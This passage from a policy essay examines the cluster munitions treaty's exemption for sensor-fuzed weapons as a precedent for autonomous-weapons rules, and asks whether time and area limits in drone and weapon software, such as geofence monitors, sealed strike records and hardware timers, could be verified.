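A munition must meet all five criteria to be exempt from the ban. If it does, it is not a cluster munition under the treaty, so parties may make, keep, sell and use it, subject to the general rules on attacks.

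The conditions on self-destruction and deactivation resemble the 1996 rules on scatterable mines, but they don't set a failure rate or a number of days. The third condition concerns the submunition's design. Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014), which implements the treaty, uses the phrase "a target that is a single object". A submunition that explodes wherever it lands fails this condition under both the treaty's wording and the Act's, but neither text requires that anyone has seen the object beforehand or that only one object in the area fits the profile.

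### Who wanted the exemption and who opposed it

The treaty came out of the Oslo Process, talks outside the United Nations that aimed to ban cluster munitions causing "unacceptable harm to civilians". During 2007 a loose group of states, most of them military allies of the United States, began to worry that such a ban would cover weapons they owned. An article in Disarmament Diplomacy names France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom as especially active in the group. The draft defined cluster munitions broadly and then listed exceptions, so states that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for excluding it.

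Delegates argued over the exception for sensor-fuzed submunitions in Dublin on 26 May 2008, four days before they adopted the treaty. The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008) lists at least a dozen delegations that opposed the exception or preferred to delete it, including Austria, Costa Rica, Mexico, Nigeria and Zambia. Denmark and Finland called it necessary. Germany said the aim was to ban munitions meant for areas and allow those meant for point targets.

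Opponents mainly objected that nobody had shown the exempted weapons to be safe. Venezuela's delegate said there was no evidence that meeting every criterion would keep a munition from being indiscriminate. Laos, which still has unexploded submunitions on its land, wanted more specific evidence before accepting any exemption. Jamaica's delegate doubted that any cluster munition caused "acceptable" harm. Spain called the limit on the number of submunitions arbitrary and complained that the draft favoured one technology over others.

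Supporters disagreed about how to write the test. Norway proposed the minimum weight as one of several conditions, all of which a munition would have to meet. France and Sweden supported the proposal, while Finland argued that figures for number and weight took no account of future technology. The ICRC favoured the weight rule because it would stop states from making up for the limit on numbers by other means, and said it would "future-proof" the treaty. The ICRC presumably reasoned that a shell can carry only a limited number of submunitions heavier than 4 kilograms, however engineers pack them.

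Negotiators dropped an important reference to area from the third condition. The draft discussed that day referred to a "point target" and to a "pre-defined area". Spain wanted the area defined so that nobody could use these weapons indiscriminately against non-military targets. It argued that a weapon's safety depended on its effects in that area, not on its launch technology. Morocco found "point target" too vague, and the ICRC mentioned that delegates were discussing more precise wording. The adopted condition refers to "a single target object" but not to a pre-defined area, and the record of the session does not explain why. Perhaps negotiators were only removing a phrase that nobody had defined, but without it the exemption does not mention where the submunition may search.

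Two days later the conference's president, Dáithí O'Ceallaigh of Ireland, presented the whole treaty as a package that delegates could not amend piece by piece. According to the Convention on Cluster Munitions' *Summary Record of Sixteenth Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Jamaica still thought the treaty should not include the exemption but accepted it because states could review it later. Honduras said it had difficulty with the exemption. Austria suggested that future meetings check whether the approach was meeting humanitarian concerns.

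O'Ceallaigh also praised the definition, telling delegates that it prohibited every cluster munition ever used in armed conflict. That was a large achievement. But if he was right, no exempted weapon had yet been used in war, so the opponents were also right that the evidence they wanted did not exist. Austria and Malta had asked for a duty to report on exempted weapons, which would have produced some evidence. The adopted treaty requires reports on cluster munitions, but its definition of that term excludes the exempted weapons.

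### Two shells that pass and a bomb that fails

SMArt 155, a German artillery shell, and BONUS, a Franco-Swedish one, each carry two sensor-fuzed submunitions. Each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms, seeks one vehicle and has the required electronics, so the treaty does not ban either shell. SMArt 155's submunitions slow their fall with parachutes, while those of BONUS use small wings and fall faster, which leaves less time to search and less time for wind to carry them off course.

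The American CBU-105 is the CBU-97 bomb with a tail kit that corrects for wind. It releases ten canisters, each of which throws out four disc-shaped submunitions known as skeets, for a total of 40. The bomb that Work used to argue against compulsory supervision had the same number. The treaty's limit is fewer than ten submunitions, so the CBU-105 fails it even if one counts canisters instead of skeets. The skeets are also too light to meet the treaty's minimum weight.

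Nonproliferation eLearning's *Cluster munitions* explains that the treaty's definition of a cluster munition was meant to exclude sensor-fuzed weapons with few submunitions, higher reliability and infrared sensors for finding vehicles. It adds that the CBU-97 is still banned because a weapon must meet every condition to be excluded. The Heritage Foundation's *The United States Should Not Join the Convention on Cluster Munitions* objected that the treaty would ban all the cluster munitions in the American arsenal, including some of its most advanced weapons.

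The critics have a point about how the weapons choose targets. A skeet, like a submunition from either shell, looks for one vehicle and fires at it. Only the conditions on number and weight, not the single-target condition, separate the CBU-105 from the two shells. Those conditions are still reasonable. If each submunition had an independent 2 per cent chance (an invented figure) of hitting a civilian vehicle, a shell with two would have about a 4 per cent chance of hitting at least one, and a bomb with 40 about a 55 per cent chance. Real errors would probably not be independent.

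However, the limit applies to each munition, not to each attack. A battery of six guns that fires three two-submunition shells from each gun releases 36 submunitions, nearly as many as one CBU-105. The British delegate in Dublin recalled the ICRC president's view that the main problems with cluster munitions were inaccuracy, unreliability and use in massive numbers. The treaty limits the number of submunitions only within each shell. The attacker would still have to justify all 36 under the rules on distinction and proportionality.

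The exempted shells are very different from older ones that France gave up, such as the Ogre. That shell scatters 63 submunitions of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, according to *Unacceptable Harm*, Borrie's (2009) history of the negotiations. The hypothetical submunition above searches a larger area but can hit only one point in it. The treaty addresses the area a weapon's explosions cover, and a sensor-fuzed weapon can search a large area while damaging very little of it.

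### Iraq, Yemen and Ukraine

The CBU-97 was the first of the three to be used in combat. doc.surf's encyclopedia article *Cluster munition* dates its first use to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American forces do not seem to have published a count of what its submunitions hit, so this use shows little more than that the weapon worked well enough for commanders to drop it.

The evidence from Yemen is better, though it is mostly about failures. The Saudi-led coalition dropped CBU-105s there in 2015. Human Rights Watch investigated several attacks that year and the next, and reported canisters on the ground with unexploded skeets still attached. American law allowed exports of cluster munitions only if no more than 1 per cent of the submunitions would fail to explode, and only for use against clearly defined military targets where no civilians were known to be present. Human Rights Watch concluded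 that the weapon did not appear to meet the reliability standard and that the coalition had used it near civilians.

A skeet that never leaves its canister fails before its sensor starts searching, so a good target profile or a short search cannot help. The devices meant to destroy or disable the skeet may also never start working. Such failures support Slovakia's warning in Dublin that munitions might still fail despite electronic safeguards and that states should consider their overall reliability. A few finds cannot establish a failure rate, because nobody outside the coalition knows how many skeets it dropped. The finds also involve a weapon that the treaty bans. SMArt 155 and BONUS release their submunitions differently and might fail more or less often.

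Ukrainian forces have reportedly fired both types of exempted shell at Russian vehicles since 2022, which could show how well the shells work in combat. Germany, France and Sweden are parties to the treaty, so they may legally supply these shells but not ordinary cluster shells. The United States is not a party, and the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025* lists at least seven American transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024, some of which passed through Germany.

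The same report records more than 1,200 people killed or injured by cluster munitions in Ukraine since February 2022. This figure is of little use in judging the exempted shells, because they are not cluster munitions under the treaty. That would require data on how many submunitions each side fired and how many hit an enemy vehicle, hit something else or lay unexploded afterwards. No army appears to have released such figures. Venezuela and Laos asked for evidence eighteen years ago, but there is still almost no public evidence on the weapons that the treaty allows.

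### The treaty after its 2026 review conference

The treaty's parties held their third review conference in Vientiane, Laos, from 14 to 18 September 2026 and agreed a five-year action plan. CEOBS's *New cluster munition action plan shows continuing momentum on climate and environment* (2026) reports that the plan strengthens commitments on clearance, risk education and the environment. A Cambodian official said the conference had strongly condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). That condemnation does not cover SMArt 155 or BONUS. Published accounts of the conference do not mention any change to Article 2(2)(c), so its 2008 test almost certainly still applies as written.

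The treaty has 112 parties and 12 further signatories. Vanuatu became the latest party on 1 March 2026, a year after Lithuania became the first state to leave. Lithuania said it needed a full range of defensive weapons, including cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster munitions ban treaty under pressure* (2026) reports no confirmed use by any party since states adopted the treaty. But five states outside the treaty (Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine) used cluster munitions between mid-2025 and mid-2026, and the United States and Türkiye have disclosed plans to send more to Ukraine. Recorded casualties worldwide rose from 314 in 2024 to at least 1,063 in 2025.

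The cluster munitions treaty offers mixed support for including technical limits in a treaty on autonomous weapons. Although parties have kept to the rules and had destroyed nearly 1.5 million cluster munitions by the end of 2023, several of the states most likely to fight with such weapons never joined. The exemption helped some countries with large armies and advanced weapons industries accept the ban. In Dublin, the Netherlands defended the text, arguing that the treaty should appeal as widely as possible. The exemption did not persuade the United States, whose own sensor-fuzed bomb did not meet its criteria.

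### What the exemption leaves open

Sensor-fuzed submunitions search briefly and over a small area because they fall, but Article 2(2)(c) does not limit search time or area. A missile could release nine drones of 5 kilograms each, with every drone designed to find and strike a single vehicle and fitted with electronic self-destruction and deactivation. Read literally, the exemption would cover this missile even if the drones circled for an hour.

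The table compares this invented missile with the Ogre shell and the illustrative two-submunition shell. The last column gives the number of moving vehicles that would be inside one submunition's search area at some point, using the open-country traffic assumed earlier.

| Munition | Submunitions | Area searched or hit | Length of search | Under the treaty | Moving vehicles in the search area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
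| Ogre shell | 63 | 10,000–18,000 m² hit | None | Banned | No search |
| Illustrative sensor-fuzed shell | 2 | 24,000 m² searched by each | 10 seconds | Exempt | About 0.01 |
| Imagined missile with nine drones | 9 | 25 km² searched by each | 1 hour | Probably exempt | About 80 |

The exemption covers only munitions that have these characteristics in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects. The area effects that worried delegates came from explosions spread over the ground, and a drone that hits one car at a time has none, which weakens any argument that the missile fails this condition. Austria's delegate had objected in Dublin that the draft set abstract criteria without knowledge of what future weapons would do. Canada replied that states could watch how weapons developed and amend the treaty by a two-thirds majority. States have not yet needed to do so, but small drones have made such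 a missile much more plausible than it was in 2008. The treaty does not cover a drone launched on its own, without a carrier.

The exemption therefore includes none of the three tests for a marked area set out earlier: uniqueness, uniformity and foreseeability. In practice, a falling submunition nearly meets the foreseeability test, because little can change in ten seconds.

### Which positions can claim the precedent

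The treaty precedent helps the ICRC's position most. More than a hundred states accepted binding numerical limits on weapons that find their own targets, and the rule on fewer than ten submunitions, each for one object, in effect caps strikes at nine per munition. The Geneva group's drafters dropped the number of engagements from one of their measures in 2026, so supporters of a cap benefit from a treaty that already contains one. The ICRC also told the Dublin conference that a special rule was justified because states regulate a particular weapon when they consider the general rules inadequate for the harm it does. But the treaty does not limit duration or area, the other limits the ICRC wants, and its numerical limits apply to hardware that an inspector can count and weigh.

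Those who would leave the limits to the commander can point out that a strict humanitarian treaty allows a weapon to pick out a vehicle with nobody watching, and lets the commander decide where and when to fire. But they have to answer the argument against national discretion that the United Kingdom made in Dublin. The United Kingdom, which had a large military and an interest in keeping some of these weapons, wanted precise common criteria because it expected practical problems if each state decided for itself which systems were prohibited.

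The "single target object" is whichever object the sensor accepts, although the words seem to favour the identity view. If an observer picks out one tank on an empty plain and the gunners fire at once, the shell probably hits the tank that the observer chose. If they fire the same shell at a wood where tanks might be hiding, no person has chosen a tank, but the treaty treats the two shots alike. To turn the condition into an identity rule, drafters would have to require that the single object be the one a person selected, and specify how sure the user must be that nothing else in the circle matches.

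The precedent is least helpful to supporters of human approval at the moment of attack, because the exempted submunitions have no link to an operator and nobody could usefully approve a shot in the last three seconds of a fall. Supporters can fairly answer that the delegates in Dublin were debating unexploded submunitions and harm spread over wide areas. Their records of 26 and 28 May contain no discussion of whether a person should choose each vehicle. A state that accepted the exemption in 2008 did not thereby agree that a weapon may choose its own targets as long as it chooses one at a time.

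## Whether time and area limits in weapon software can be verified

An inspector can count and weigh the submunitions in a shell, but a ten-minute limit in a drone's software is only a number in its memory. Anyone relying on such a limit needs to know whether the weapon stops when it should, whether the limit was set to ten minutes for the strike in question, and whether another state can confirm either point without taking the attacker's word for it. Engineers have good evidence that a limit can work. There are proposals for recording how a force set the limit, but no working system, and another state can confirm very little.

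### Monitors that stop a drone at a boundary

In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, stopped responding to commands during a test and entered protected airspace around Washington. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues use the incident to show why a drone needs a dependable geofence in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. Commercial geofences usually share a processor and sensors with the autopilot, so one fault can disable both. Nobody knew how reliable these geofences were.

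The same NASA group built Safeguard, a geofence monitor in a separate unit. Young, Dill and colleagues described it in *SAFEGUARD* (2017). Before take-off, the operator loads the corners of one area the drone must stay inside and of any areas it must avoid. In flight, the unit tracks its own position and calculates how far the drone would travel if its motors stopped. It warns the autopilot before the drone gets that close to a boundary, so that the drone has a chance to turn back. If the drone does get that close, the unit triggers a separate mechanism that cuts the power, opens a parachute or forces a landing.

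The stopping distance is longer for a fast weapon. If a drone at height *h* and speed *v* simply falls when its motors stop, then without air resistance it travels

*v* × √(2*h*/*g*)

before it lands, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. In one NASA test, the drone flew 30 metres up at 8 metres a second, which gives about 20 metres. A drone 100 metres up at 25 metres a second would travel about 113 metres. A monitor that worked in this way could not let the drone fly at that speed inside a square less than about 226 metres wide, so it could never enforce the 20-metre box from the earlier example. A winged drone might glide much further.

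The researchers also proved mathematically that parts of the boundary software are correct. One of Safeguard's methods draws a ray outwards from the drone's position and counts how many edges of the area it crosses. An odd number means the drone is inside. The team used a computer proof tool to verify many of this method's small functions, including the one that decides whether the ray crosses a given edge. These proofs assume numbers with unlimited decimal places, but a real processor rounds them. So the team compared the running code with its mathematical specification on 500 polygons, with 200 test points each, and checked that any point where the two disagreed lay very close to an edge.

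Dill and colleagues called complete formal assurance "elusive". Proof software has improved greatly since then, so engineers could probably prove more of the code correct today. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) includes an example monitor that calculates how soon an aircraft will reach the edge of its permitted area.

Proof is practical here because the monitor is small. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), a paper on drone computing, notes that formal methods are difficult to scale to AI models with millions of parameters. Engineers may therefore be able to prove that a weapon will stop at the edge of its area, but not which truck its recognition software will pick inside that area.

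*Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*, by Moore, Balachandran and colleagues, covers 123 research flights between June 2017 and March 2018, some of them without Safeguard on board. In one set of flight tests, the drone repeatedly crossed the same boundary while Safeguard only recorded its warnings. In another, the team simulated an autopilot failure, and Safeguard landed the drone before it reached a forbidden road junction. The team observed no false alarms and no missed detections. In later tests, NASA (2020) used Safeguard's signal to shut down two drones in flight and measured how they fell.

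These are strong results, but the tests used multi-rotor drones, mostly over NASA's own campus, and nobody was trying to interfere with them. The team was still working out how to allow for wind, for example by assuming the worst forecast or forbidding take-off above a certain wind speed. A weapon would also have to make its warhead safe before it came down. The monitor limits only where the drone flies, so a drone armed with missiles could stay inside its boundary and fire at a truck outside it.

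### When satellite positioning fails

A boundary is useful only if the weapon can determine its own position accurately. In the NASA flights, satellite reception was sometimes poor at low altitude along one street and around a large steel gantry. The researchers tested a second positioning system that uses small radio transmitters on the ground, and were still comparing it with satellite positioning when they reported. An attacker could rarely place such transmitters around a road in enemy territory, where jamming is also most likely. False satellite signals are a worse problem than lost ones, because the monitor may treat a wrong position as correct.

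If a weapon loses satellite positioning, it can estimate its position from its own motion sensors, but the error grows. Suppose it is at the centre of a one-kilometre square, 500 metres from the nearest edge, and the error grows by 2 metres a second. The weapon needs 113 metres to come down, as before, so the monitor can guarantee containment for only (500 − 113) / 2 seconds, or a little over three minutes. The monitor should then end the flight, even if the commander allowed ten minutes. In effect, losing satellite positioning turns the area limit into a time limit. A monitor that ignored the growing error could let the weapon leave the area without detecting a violation.

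A time limit is easier to verify than an area limit because a clock needs no satellites and engineers can test it on a bench. Deciding what starts the clock is harder. A device can detect launch reliably. But if the limit runs from the last sighting of the truck a person chose as the target, a tracker that has switched to a similar truck will keep restarting the clock, and the weapon could follow the wrong truck for an hour even though the timer is working correctly.

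### A sealed record of one strike

Investigators cannot tell from even a well-tested timer what limit a commander chose on a particular day. They need a record that nobody could have altered afterwards. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, proposed such a record for a treaty that would require a human decision for each use of force. They considered it "virtually impossible" to verify that a weapon's software contains no autonomous option, and thought states would find the attempt far too intrusive. Investigators would instead use the record after a suspicious attack to check whether a person had controlled it.

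One proposed verification method relies on a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single bit of the file, the hash no longer matches. The state would keep the full record of each engagement. A "glass box" on the operator's console, with published hardware and software, would store only the record's hash and the time. A second box on the armed vehicle would record the moment of firing. Inspectors from a treaty body would periodically collect the hashes, which on their own reveal nothing useful about the attack.

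Gubrud and Altmann wanted to prove that a person gave the command, so their record does not specifically include time or area limits. A signed mission file could add them. The file would state the limits, and the commander would approve it with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. The weapon would accept only a signed file. If an armed drone released the weapon at the ammunition truck, the record might look like this:

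| Time from release | What the record contains | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Last two minutes before | Video of the soldiers loading crates and the truck leaving; a view of the operator's hands and screen | The state |
| 10 seconds before | Signed mission file: one tracked truck, 90 seconds, two kilometres of road, one strike | The state |
| 0 seconds | Release command, with codes for the operator and commander | The state; the console's box stores the hash and time |
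| 1 second after | Launch of the weapon | The drone's box |
| 60 seconds after | The weapon's last picture and position before impact | The state, if the link held |

Suppose villagers report that a missile hit a farmer's truck seven minutes after this release, and a phone video confirms the time. The treaty body could ask the state for the record and check it against the stored hash. If the mission file sets a limit of 90 seconds, either the timer failed or the missile came from a different release. The state could not easily invent a later release to explain the strike, because the boxes would contain no matching code. If the state had changed the limit from 90 seconds to 900 after the strike, the record would not match the hash.

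Gubrud and Altmann envisage that the state could reveal only selected details to an inquiry. One way to do this is to seal each part of the record separately, so that the state can open the time limit but keep the video secret. A part as short as a time limit would need random digits added before sealing. Otherwise, anyone with its hash could hash likely values, such as 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and see which one matched.

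The record has a gap at the end of the flight, when the limits matter most. The proposal puts the second box on a vehicle that survives the attack, but a munition that destroys itself on impact also destroys its log, so it must send its last data by radio before it hits. If jamming cuts the link, the record shows the limit the commander set but not whether the weapon stayed within it. Investigators would then have to compare the mission file with the place and time of the impact.

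A hash also cannot show that the record was accurate when the box sealed it. Gubrud and Altmann acknowledge that it is difficult to prove that a command came from a particular person. The system does not detect a weapon that the state never registered. But a state would have to create a false record before the strike, when it might not know what it would need to hide, and the record would have to agree with evidence outside the state's control.

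The parts needed are ordinary. Safeguard already records flight data like an aircraft's black box, so one small unit could both enforce a boundary and record the flight. But Gubrud and Altmann called their design a conceptual sketch, and no treaty has adopted it.

### Why inspectors cannot simply read the setting

Intelligence agencies are unlikely to notice a longer limit, because the setting leaves no outward trace. Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, expected inspections and national intelligence to reveal any prohibited activity large enough to be a strategic threat. That is plausible for a programme to develop autonomous weapons, which needs long and conspicuous tests, but a force that already has the weapon can change its limit without such a programme.

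If 5 per cent of a large stock had a longer limit than the state declared, inspectors would have to check about 60 weapons at random for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. That is feasible, but the result would be valid only until someone changed the settings. Operators have to adjust the settings for each target, so a change after an inspection would not be suspicious.

Inspectors could compare a hash of the installed program with one that the state had declared, which would show whether the program had changed without revealing its code. But a matching hash does not show what the program does, and the weapon's own computer might report a false one. To learn more, inspectors would need the code itself. Türkiye has already rejected this, and the United Nations transcript records its objection to sharing source code, proprietary technologies and training data. Many other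 states would probably object too, since an enemy who knew a weapon's code could look for ways to defeat it.

### How an update removed DJI's no-fly zones

The Chinese company DJI, the leading maker of small drones, has shown publicly how an update can alter a limit. DJI introduced geofencing in 2013 as a voluntary safety feature. According to Fortune (2015), its drones compared their satellite position with a map of restricted areas and would not enter those areas, although users with verified accounts could temporarily unlock some of them.

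On 13 January 2025, DJI began replacing these zones in the United States with warnings. A drone that would previously have stopped at the edge of an airport's zone now only alerts its operator, who can fly on. DJI (2025) explained that aviation authorities now publish their own maps, that regulations make the operator responsible, and that remote identification makes enforcement easier. In *DJI replaces geofences with advisories*, an article for an American pilots' association, Moore reports suspicions, which DJI denied, that the change was retaliation for a step towards a US ban on its drones.

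The drones' hardware did not have to change. Operators had to connect the app to the internet and press "Update", so for a while two identical drones could have behaved differently at the same boundary. The change reached countries at different times, starting with the United Kingdom and several EU states in January 2024. An inspector who tested a drone in the United States in December 2024 could have correctly reported that it stopped at the boundary, and that report could have been out of date within weeks.

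DJI announced that it was removing its limit, and anyone with one of its drones could test the result. An armed force would have little reason to announce a similar update, and outsiders could not test its weapons. But DJI was free to remove the limit because the limit was voluntary. A legal duty to keep a limit would make a secret update a breach, though it would not help outsiders detect the update.

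### Limits built into the hardware

A limit that depends on a physical part is easier to check. The table compares four kinds.

| Limit | What sets it | What an outsider could check | How it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel or battery | Its capacity and the weapon's consumption | A rough maximum, from size and weight | Someone fits a larger tank or battery |
| Physical timer | A component in each copy | Its actual duration, by testing samples | Someone replaces the part |
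| Maximum in the program | The manufacturer's code | Little without access to the code | An update |
| Limit for one mission | The operator or commander | Nothing without records | A new setting before any flight |

Fuel and batteries usually set limits that are much too loose. A drone that flies at 25 metres a second for 30 minutes can travel 45 kilometres, so it could reach any point in an area of about 6,400 square kilometres, roughly twice the size of a full-sized kill box. A weapon that runs out of power may also land with a live warhead.

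A physical timer can set a much tighter limit. It could start at launch and disconnect the warhead's fuze after a fixed period, regardless of the main software. The manufacturer could choose a different period for each type of weapon, and commanders could set shorter limits in software for particular strikes. Inspectors could test a sample, and their findings would still hold after they left unless someone rebuilt the weapons. They would also need evidence from the field, because American mine timers failed far more often in Kuwait than in tests.

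A fixed timer cannot adapt to different places. An army that wanted to use the same drone over a busy road and an empty desert would press for the longer period suited to the desert, and the timer would do little to protect traffic on the road. There also seems to be no equally simple device for limiting area. A fibre-optic cable limits how far an operator can steer a drone, but a drone with suitable software might continue after the cable ended. A boundary that follows a particular stretch of road has to be set in software.

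### What national weapon reviews can examine

For now, a state's own reviewers are best placed to examine these limits in its weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires parties to review whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), a paper by the organisation Article 36, which is named after that rule, suggests questions for these reviews. Reviewers would ask whether a commander can restrict the area and period of an attack enough to judge its consequences and whether circumstances might change in the meantime. They would also ask whether the weapon reports back enough for the commander to decide if it should continue.

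The paper argues that a change to software, or a new connection between existing components, should lead to another review. That makes sense for an update that raises a weapon's maximum search time from ten minutes to eight hours, but reviewers cannot examine every mission file. They could instead approve a range of settings for specified surroundings, such as up to ten minutes on land and longer over open sea. The weapon could then reject any file outside the approved range, and the force would need a new review to widen that range.

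Article 36 also wants reviewers to check whether a commander can change the operating parameters after activation. This helps human control, since a commander who sees a school bus can shrink the area. But it also makes the limit harder to verify, because the same link could be used to extend the search. A reasonable design would let an operator reduce a limit at any time, require a new signature to extend one, and log both kinds of change.

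Proposals in Geneva rely on the same national procedures. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for legal reviews, realistic testing and a further review of modifications that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets or what effects it will have. A much longer time limit would arguably count as such a modification. The draft also said that states "must" have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may involve violations of the law. It made the exchange of review practices voluntary and did not provide for outside inspection.

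The wording on legal reviews seems to have become firmer during 2026. The December draft used "should", but shortly before the group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate listed the paragraph on reviews among those that used "must". Türkiye, however, reads "must" as adding nothing to a state's existing obligations. On that reading, a state that is not party to the Protocol keeps considerable freedom over what to examine.

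Buyers may have more influence than inspectors. According to UNODA, the Stockholm institute SIPRI presented a report in March 2026 on procurement, the stage at which states specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews and technical checks. A government could refuse to buy any drone that lacks an independent monitor and a protected log, and could test both before paying. It would then know something about drones of the same model that other countries own, though not about their settings. Boulanin argues in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* that states have a strong reason to share information about reviews because testing is expensive and requires expertise.

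### Binding rules without full verification

A manufacturer or armed force can test whether a timer or boundary works, and can record the limits set for each strike. No armed force seems to have published weapon test results comparable to NASA's for Safeguard. Other states can estimate a weapon's endurance from its hardware, test a copy they have bought or captured, and establish where and when a strike landed, but they cannot confirm the limits set for that strike unless the attacker opens its records or the weapon's memory survives.

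This does not rule out a treaty. Gubrud and Altmann point out that states regularly respect the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, although neither ban has any compliance measures. For landmines, a network of non-governmental organisations does much of the monitoring. But breaking a time limit could be more tempting than fielding a banned laser, because a commander whose weapon is about to stop searching could gain a military advantage simply by entering a longer time limit.

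A treaty could address this by requiring things that leave evidence, such as a physical timer with a published maximum for each type of weapon, an independent monitor for any boundary, and a sealed record of the limits for every release. States would not have to hand over their code. A state could still refuse to open a record after a suspicious strike. But if the treaty required it to keep the record and produce it on request, other parties could establish that the refusal was a breach without knowing what the limit had been.
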